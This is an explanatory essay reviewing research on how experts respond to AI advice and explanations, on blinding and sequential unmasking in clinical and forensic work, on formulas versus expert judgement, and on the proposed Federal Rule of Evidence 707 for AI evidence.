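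But when physicians are right 11.5% of the time, their accuracy can't fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but her accuracy would have stayed the same, so the results would have shown no harm.

The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found more "deferential" participants among the students. A participant counted as deferential if all of their correct answers came when the AI was right. This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Given two cases that the AI got wrong, a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both wrong, and so could easily count as deferential. Knowledge probably protects people to some extent, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

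In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians what was causing patients' breathing to fail. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time, which left more room for their accuracy to fall. Advice from a reasonably good AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them.

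The heat maps could have exposed the bias, since they highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. But they made a difference of only about two points, which could easily be chance. An explanation can contain the clue a reader needs and still not help her if she doesn't look for it or recognise it.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI, with a diagnosis from GPT-4, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with a diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists find the AI's errors.

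Their other figures count against that conclusion. When the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the full reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output, which contained little or no explanation. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. In cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Format still mattered in another way, since radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed the AI's first choice 80% of the time when both that choice and its explanation were wrong.

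Explanations can also make professionals more confident. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes 116 clinicians who diagnosed skin lesions first alone, then with an AI's diagnoses, and finally with explanations too. The explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI. Since everyone saw the explanations last, practice might account for some of the extra confidence. A rise in confidence is useful only if it occurs mainly for correct diagnoses. Xu and colleagues found some sign of this among physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with a written explanation than when they worked alone. Among lay people, written explanations made the match worse when the AI was wrong.

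### Persuasive reasons for rejecting good ideas

Outside medicine, too, explanations have increased compliance without improving decisions. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Evaluators screened real applications with no AI, with a language model's recommendation, or with the same recommendation and a written explanation.

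*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, among the 228 evaluators, AI recommendations without explanations improved decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of people without AI. They became especially likely to accept its advice to reject a project, including projects that an independent panel of experts thought should go forward. The researchers attribute this to evaluators reading the persuasive text instead of checking the application themselves.

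"Better" here means closer to the expert panel's opinion, since nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded. If the panel was wrong about some projects, the AI's advice to reject them may have been sound. But the two groups with AI saw the same recommendations, so the explanations probably caused the extra compliance.

### Advice that agrees with the expert

Experts may also judge an AI's advice by whether it agrees with them. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students a mock AI system's recommendations for assessing and prioritising patients. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted them. Whether that scepticism was justified depends on how expert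 they really were.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with help from a real AI model. For cases where a participant's first and final estimates were both wrong, the researchers used regression to work out how much weight participants gave to their first estimate and to the AI when making their final one.

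| AI's estimate | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the pathologist's (within 15 points) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| Further away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because the AI had more influence when it shared the pathologist's mistake. The weights are less reliable than they look, because when two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell which one a person followed. The researchers also filtered only the first group, keeping only cases where the pathologist, the AI and the final estimate were all too high or all too low.

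A simpler measure of influence showed a much smaller difference. It runs from 0 (the pathologist kept her first estimate) to 1 (she adopted the AI's). The average was 0.55 when the AI's estimate was close and 0.49 when it wasn't. The pathologists never made a second estimate without AI, so some of the change in their estimates may be ordinary inconsistency.

Becoming more confident when someone else agrees can also be reasonable. Suppose a pathologist and an AI each sort 80% of samples correctly into "enough tumour cells for a genetic test" and "too few" (the figures are invented). If their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 64% of samples and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they will be right 94% of the time.

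Now suppose they tend to misjudge the same samples, so that both are right on 75% of samples and both are wrong on 15%. Each is still right 80% of the time, but when they agree they are right only 83% of the time. A pathologist who assumes their mistakes are independent will be 94% confident when she should be 83% confident. Shared mistakes are likely if the AI learned from labels that pathologists supplied. The pathologist's bias is then to treat the AI as an independent opinion, when it is much like a second fingerprint examiner who already knows the first one's conclusion.

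Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk that ear infections would return. Almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI agreed with it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. Those physicians were already wrong, and many would have remained so without the AI, so these errors can't all be attributed to it. Its agreement would have done harm where it led them to skip further checks.

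When the pathologists had only ten seconds per image, they relied more on the AI in general, but whether it agreed with their first estimate mattered less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a follow-up analysis of this kind of task, found that wrong advice led to larger errors under time pressure. The AI still improved the pathologists' overall performance, and more experienced pathologists seemed to depend on it less. Experts can therefore accept or reject AI advice too readily, depending on how rushed they are and what they already believe.

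### A biased reader and an unfaithful explanation

Suppose a radiologist expects pneumonia, and an AI reports pneumonia because of a marker in the corner of the X-ray. A language model then generates an explanation that cites a hazy patch in the right lung. The patch seems to give her a third reason to believe the diagnosis, besides her own impression and the AI's output, but she had already seen it and the AI hadn't used it. A faithful explanation would have cited the marker, giving her a reason to doubt the AI.

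If the AI had reported the film as normal instead, the language model would have written that the lungs looked clear. The radiologist could then have pointed to the patch and dismissed both the explanation and the diagnosis. A reader who accepts the AI only when it agrees with her will make the same decisions as she would alone, so the AI can't correct her mistakes, though it can make her more confident in them.

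There is some evidence that clinicians read explanations in this way. Rosbach and colleagues summarise a study by Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, in which participants decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants used the AI's explanations to justify their first decision, but kept to that decision when the explanations went against it.

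Checking the facts in an explanation may not reveal that it leaves out the real reason for a decision. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 people chose between pairs of job candidates with help from a supposed AI that favoured either men or women. Some participants saw explanations such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." The researchers had chosen the pairs so that the favoured candidate was always better in at least one respect. A participant who checked would have found that candidate B did have less education, though the real reason for the recommendation was B's sex.

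Only 8 of the 294 participants reported noticing the bias. More may have noticed it, because the question about the AI was open-ended and optional. When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the AI 70% of the time. Afterwards, they chose between new candidates without the AI. Those who had seen only recommendations tended to favour the same sex as the AI had, while those who had also seen explanations tended to favour the other sex. The explanations may have made people uneasy about the recommendations without revealing what was wrong, but the experiment doesn't establish why they favoured the other sex.

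Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), also found that explanations could have opposing effects. Their 200 participants put items into price categories with an AI's help. Explanations made people think the AI was more competent and more responsible for the result, and people who thought so more often abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Once the researchers accounted for these two effects, explanations made people less likely to abandon a right answer. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not these attitudes, so people who held them may have differed from the others in other ways.

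People with something to lose may avoid reading an explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see an AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI reached them. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were especially likely to skip the explanation when they knew it might involve race or gender. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. They therefore seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

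## What blinding, independent review and fixed rules achieve

Experts are often unaware of what has influenced them, and readers seldom notice what an explanation leaves out. A hospital or laboratory can still reduce bias by changing how people work, such as by hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second. If such measures help, how sceptical we should be of a conclusion depends partly on how the expert reached it and who checked it.

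### Blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trial

The most direct evidence about blinding comes from clinical trials. An assessor judging whether patients have improved may expect those who received the new treatment to do better, if the assessor knows who they are. Hróbjartsson and colleagues searched for trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same patients, one knowing who had received the treatment and the other not.

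Their first review (2012) covered 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. It compared odds ratios, here the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio means a more effective treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', an exaggeration of 36%.

Suppose 200 patients take a drug and 200 take a placebo (the figures are invented). Blinded assessors find that 90 patients on the drug and 100 on the placebo are still ill. The odds of still being ill are 90/110 with the drug and 100/100 with the placebo, so the odds ratio is 0.82. Multiplying this by 0.64 gives an odds ratio of about 0.52 for unblinded assessors. If they also count 100 patients on the placebo as still ill, they count only about 69 on the drug.

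| Assessors | Still ill on the drug | Still ill on the placebo | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 90 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 10 patients |
| Unblinded | 69 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 31 patients |

The blinded result could easily be due to chance, while the unblinded one looks like strong evidence that the drug works. Yet the two sets of assessors disagree about only 21 of the 400 patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also found that assessors in the real trials mostly agreed, and that the exaggeration came from misjudging a few patients.

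The 36% is an average whose true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 57%, and in some trials the unblinded assessors were less favourable to the treatment than the blinded ones. In a second review (2013) of 16 trials that measured subjective outcomes on a scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 68% on average, with a plausible range from 14% to 230%.

Trials with two sets of assessors are unusual, and researchers may use them mainly when they expect bias. In 2020, Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared separate blinded and unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) and found no difference in estimated benefit on average. This comparison is less direct because separate trials differ in many ways besides blinding, but it is a good reason not to subtract 36% from every unblinded result. Blinding sometimes prevents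 a large error, but nobody can tell from an unblinded result alone whether blinding would have prevented one.

### Blind review of bullets and cartridge cases

Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) studied blind review in real firearms cases in the Netherlands. One examiner compared bullets or cartridge cases, and a second reviewed the work. In non-blind reviews, the second examiner saw the first one's photographs, interpretation and proposed conclusion, but in blind reviews saw only the photographs.

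The two examiners disagreed in 12.5% of non-blind reviews and 42.3% of blind ones. The researchers found no clear sign that examiners with higher professional status had more influence on the final conclusion, although they had expected this.

If the two groups of cases were equally difficult, the non-blind reviewers would have disagreed with the first conclusion in 42% of their cases had they not seen it. They agreed in 87.5%, so roughly a third of their agreements depended on seeing it.

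The study can't show that the blind reviewers were more accurate, because nobody knew for certain which gun had fired each bullet. Some of the disagreements were probably small, since Dutch examiners use a scale to report how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, and two examiners can differ by one step. The blind reviews also weren't completely independent, because the first examiner supplied the photographs. An examiner who expects a match may photograph only the marks that agree.

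Even so, the Dutch figures make it more likely that the near-total agreement in the FBI's fingerprint unit came from weak checks than from nearly perfect work.

### Sequential unmasking

A fingerprint examiner can't work completely blind, because she has to see the suspect's print to compare it with the one from the crime scene. Sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling the order in which she receives information:

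1. She examines the trace from the crime scene without seeing any suspect's sample.
2. She records what the trace shows and what she concludes from it.
3. She sees the reference sample, such as the suspect's print, and compares the two.
4. She receives any other information relevant to her task, and records whether it changes her judgement.

The method began with DNA analysis. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) describes how an analyst would use it in a rape case. The sample may contain several people's DNA, so she first lists every profile its contributors could have. She then sees the profiles of people whose DNA she would expect to find, such as the victim and the victim's husband, and works out what profiles the remaining contributors could have. She records those possible profiles before she sees the suspect's profile.

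The order matters because an ambiguous trace can support several readings, and a suspect's profile makes one of them look obvious. *Biased and Biasing* applies the same idea to other evidence. For instance, jurors should hear an unclear recording before they read its transcript.

Sequential unmasking can't remove every bias. Thompson points out that DNA from a crime scene is sometimes incomplete, so an analyst may have to judge whether part of a suspect's profile has failed to show up in the sample. She makes that judgement after seeing his profile, and any background information she has could still influence her.

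The Mayfield case shows another weakness. The FBI examiner recorded a first reading of the print but changed most of it after seeing Mayfield's. Recording a first judgement does little good if the expert can revise it freely and nobody asks why. It would help more if the reviewer saw both versions and the reason for each change.

Thompson also recommends dividing the work between two people. A case manager talks to the police, learns the facts and decides which tests to run. The analyst learns only what she needs for the test, such as what kind of surface a print came from. This arrangement addresses the concern that a completely uninformed analyst might run the wrong test.

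Few laboratories did any of this when Thompson wrote. Thompson quotes the notes of a DNA analyst in Virginia who had heard that the suspect might have committed other rapes and wrote "Need this case to put S. away". An evolutionary biologist, by contrast, told Thompson that she couldn't publish her research or get major funding if she read her finches' DNA without blinding.

### Line-ups and planted cases

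Laboratories can also place the suspect's print in a line-up with prints from people known to be innocent. Suppose an examiner is inclined to declare a match because she has heard about a confession. If there are six prints and she doesn't know which is the suspect's, an unjustified match will usually be to one of the other five, and the laboratory will recognise the mistake.

*Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments in which line-ups reduced the effect of suggestive information and protected innocent suspects from wrong matches. The second found that line-ups would also work if laboratories used them only to verify matches, which would take fewer resources. The first repeated and extended an earlier study of novices, so the results may not fully apply to trained examiners. Line-ups would also have done little to help Mayfield, because a few randomly chosen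 prints would have looked much less like the print on the bag than his did.

A laboratory can find out how often its examiners are wrong by slipping fake cases with known answers into their normal work. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does this. The fakes have to be convincing enough that examiners don't realise they are being tested, which is difficult because real evidence is often dirty and decayed.

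Without independent checks, experts can judge their own accuracy very poorly. Albright and colleagues describe a forensic witness who told a court that his error rate was zero because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. If his testimony helped to convict them, their convictions are not evidence that he was right.

### Does context make experts more accurate?

Some forensic scientists object to blinding, saying that background information helps them get the right answer. If a suspect has confessed to touching a window, the print on the window is probably his, so an examiner who considers the confession will be right more often. These scientists compare themselves to physicians, since nobody would ask a physician to ignore a patient's symptoms.

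Thompson accepts that information such as a confession can make an examiner right more often, but argues that it makes her evidence less useful to the court. He calls this the "criminalist's paradox". It arises because an examiner has to decide how much similarity is enough to declare a match, and hearing about a confession may lower that threshold. She may then accept prints she would otherwise have doubted.

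In this example with invented figures, other evidence points to each of 10,000 suspects. Of these, 9,000 left the print and 1,000 didn't. The examiner must answer "match" or "no match" for each one.

| | Examiner works blind | Examiner knows the other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the 9,000 who left the print | 7,200 (80%) | 8,100 (90%) |
| Matches among the 1,000 who didn't | 1 (0.1%) | 10 (1%) |
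| Correct answers overall | 82% | 91% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 800 | 90 |

The informed examiner is right more often because most of these suspects did leave the print, and a lower threshold catches more of them. But she also wrongly matches ten people instead of one. All ten already have other evidence against them, so the fingerprint was their best chance of being cleared. The likelihood ratio falls from 800 to 90, so a match is much weaker evidence. Jurors who don't know this will give the match too much weight.

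Thompson makes the same point with smaller changes. If the chance of a false match rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the match loses half its value as evidence. Albright and colleagues describe Thompson's later, more detailed model, in which irrelevant information that lowers examiners' thresholds can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. They add that error rates from ordinary validation studies may not apply to casework, because examiners who know they are being tested may use a different threshold.

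Thompson's article also describes a real case in which two pieces of evidence reinforced each other. A Texas court convicted Josiah Sutton of rape after the victim identified him and a DNA analyst reported that he could have contributed to a mixed sample. The analyst knew about the identification before she ran the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result before she testified. Later DNA testing proved him innocent.

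Context can still be useful despite the paradox. In the invented example, the informed examiner correctly matched another 900 people, some of whom may have been dangerous. The argument for blinding her is that the jury can get the same benefit by considering the confession itself, without weakening the fingerprint evidence. That argument doesn't apply to someone who makes the final decision. A physician choosing a treatment should use everything she knows, and so should a medical examiner deciding whether a death was suicide.

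Loy and Irwig reviewed the research in 2004 and found that clinical information tended to improve the reading of diagnostic tests, mostly because readers detected more disease without raising more false alarms. Thompson therefore goes too far in answering "a resounding no" to the question of whether knowing the full case improves the judgements of specialists such as forensic scientists. Thompson groups radiologists with them because radiologists report to another physician who makes the diagnosis, and cites a study in which clinical information greatly increased false alarms from heart scans.

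A radiologist can avoid choosing between these two risks by recording an opinion from the film alone, then reading the request form and adding a second opinion. The treating physician would see both and know how much of the final diagnosis came from the film.

### Replacing the expert with a formula

A more drastic remedy is to replace expert interpretation with rules fixed in advance. Oh rejects this proposal, but formulas have done well in decades of research comparing them with experts.

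Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas on questions about health and behaviour, such as diagnosing a mental illness or predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The rest, roughly half, showed little difference. Experts with more experience did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

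Formulas do better partly because they are consistent. In 1970, Goldberg fitted equations to the diagnoses that 29 clinicians had made from personality-test scores, with one equation for each clinician, much as judgement analysis does. The equations usually diagnosed patients slightly better than the clinicians they modelled. An equation always gives the same answer for the same scores, whereas a clinician may be tired, distracted or still thinking about the previous patient.

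The terms of a simple formula are also a faithful explanation of its score. If the formula adds two points for smoking and three for high cholesterol, those points produced the score, though they may still be bad reasons for it.

However, most of the successful formulas in Grove's results came from data about past cases, so the results don't support every kind of rule. An "if-then" rule that an expert writes from memory may just preserve her mistakes. Building a good formula also requires many past cases with known outcomes, which are often missing in fields where experts get little feedback.

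Most of the formulas also only combined information that somebody else had collected. A rule might set how much a shadow on an X-ray counts, but a person or an image classifier still has to decide whether there is a shadow. Some countries have required fingerprint examiners to find at least 12 matching points before declaring a match. The FBI examiner in Mayfield's case believed he had found 15, which would have satisfied that rule. His bias affected which points he saw, and counting them couldn't correct it.

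Formulas can fail on unusual cases too. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

An expert who overrules a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves on it only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of cases, and an expert overrules it 200 times (again, the figures are invented). She is good at spotting its mistakes, so it is wrong in 40% of those cases, twice its usual rate. She corrects 80 mistakes but creates 120 new ones. A hospital could let experts overrule a formula only for listed reasons, and check later whether overruling it for each reason had improved the results.

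### When biased people argue well

When members of a group are biased in different directions, letting them argue may work better than trying to make each of them neutral. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber defend this idea in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), where they propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their arguments. On this view, if one person looks only for support for her own opinion, someone who disagrees will look for the arguments against it, so the group still hears both sides.

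Their theory predicts that people will be harder to convince with other people's arguments than with their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this with a version of the choice-blindness trick. Participants solved reasoning problems and justified their answers. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own justifications as if it came from somebody else. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

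Groups can also solve problems that most individuals get wrong. In a standard puzzle, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose E and 4. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

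That puzzle suits groups unusually well because anyone who finds the answer can prove it to the others. When two firearms examiners disagree about some scratches, neither can prove the answer that way, so the more senior or more confident one may win.

The philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor found that a group might benefit from bias even if its members only share data. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, they simulated scientists choosing between two options, which we can think of as treatments. Each scientist uses the treatment she thinks is better and shares her results with others in her network. The group may give up on the better treatment after some bad luck. For example, a treatment that works for 55% of patients will help four or fewer of the first ten about a quarter of the time. If everyone then switches to the other treatment, nobody collects the results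 that would correct the mistake.

In the simulation, biased scientists sometimes ignored results that seemed unlikely given what they already believed. Moderate bias often helped the group, because some scientists kept testing an unpopular treatment long enough to find out whether it worked. A stronger form of bias made the group worse at finding the truth, because too many scientists held on to mistaken beliefs.

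This result comes from simulated scientists who report honestly and can always collect more data. It is little help to a patient who sees one biased physician, or to a field in which almost everyone has the same bias. If most journal reviewers in a field hold the same view, for example, the bias that Mahoney found will suppress the disagreement that the group needs.

Argument therefore works best after blinding. If the second examiner reaches her own conclusion before seeing her colleague's, the two may have a real disagreement to discuss, which might not have arisen if she had read her colleague's conclusion first.

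### Testing what an AI explanation suggests

Researchers can test whether an AI explanation is faithful to the model by altering the model or its input. Scientists who use a model to learn about a disease also need to know whether the patterns it highlights are real, which these tests don't show.

To test a pattern that AI explanations had highlighted, Klein and colleagues measured how close islets lay to fat cells in people with and without type 2 diabetes. According to Oh, the researchers also measured patterns of scarring and the shape of structures in the tissue. Their statistical model allowed for differences between patient groups and between staining methods, and some of the associations were statistically significant.

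The test was better than trusting the heat maps, because the distances could have been the same in both groups. But it doesn't seem to have used independent data. Klein and colleagues describe building one collection of tissue images, training their models on it, and then measuring the features the explanations had revealed. Oh calls the validation systematic but mentions no new set of patients.

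This matters because a model learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, including chance differences. Suppose researchers measure 100 features that are unrelated to each other and to diabetes. At the usual 5% level, at least one will differ "significantly" between the groups 99% of the time. If an explanation leads the researchers to that feature and they test it on the same patients, it will pass, but on new patients it would have only a 5% chance of passing. Klein and colleagues didn't search in quite this way, and their finding about fat cells may well be right, but testing it on the same tissue is weaker evidence than "validated" suggests.

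Oh reports that the closeness of fat cells to the islets suggests that chemical signals from the cells affect the islets. Even a successful test on new patients wouldn't confirm this, because measuring a distance can't show that it causes anything. It also wouldn't show that the model used the distance to make its predictions. The researchers had chosen which six substances to stain, so their expectations had already limited what the model could discover.

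An expert's hunch needs the same kind of check. If a pathologist noticed the fat cells while looking through these slides, measuring them on the same slides would also be weak confirmation of her hunch.

### A courtroom standard for AI output

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs which expert explanations a jury may hear in American federal courts. The side offering an expert must show that her testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. If the expert used AI, the judge can examine the AI under the same rule.

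The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. No rule squarely prevents this. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, worries about facial-recognition results presented by someone who only pressed a button and doesn't know how the system works.

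The committee responded with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. Under the rule, "machine-generated" output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702. A revised draft from May 2026 would ordinarily require the side offering the output to have an expert explain how the AI reliably produced it, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests and studies that found a low error rate.

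Under the draft's official note, a judge should also usually exclude the output of an AI system that nobody can explain, but an expert could make up for the missing explanation by describing how the system learned and showing that it makes few errors. Similarly, under Rule 702, experts who rely mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for it.

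The one remaining difference the committee sees is that lawyers can cross-examine a person but not a program. It suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Cross-examination can expose a weak method or a conflict of interest, but it is a poor way to discover an influence the expert doesn't know about. Testing a program with altered inputs could reveal more if the other side has access to the program, and under the note, judges should consider whether it does.

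Holding AI to the standard for human experts would offer little protection if judges applied it as loosely as they have to some of those experts. Albright and colleagues say that scientists and many lawyers regard the existing standards for scientific evidence as "often leaky, ineffective, and inadequate" in practice.

Of the 59 comments on the proposal that arrived by the deadline, 3 supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the organisation was in favour because AI output often works like expert testimony and so should meet the same standard.

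The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem (Williams, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). The American Bar Association also called the new rule redundant (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts were already seeing AI evidence offered without experts, especially in criminal cases.

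Another objection was that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out in its comment, WLF (2026), that the term, taken literally, includes a computer printout. The revised draft replaces it with "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This is narrower, but could still cover quite ordinary software.

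Some critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to replace experts with AI, because it described a way to do so. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this". If Roth is right, the rule would make such evidence harder to use, although some lawyers might still get the idea from it.

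In May 2026, the committee decided not to seek another round of comments on the revised draft, and planned to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By the autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin, whose article proposes using the rules on hearsay instead, says the states haven't agreed on a solution either.
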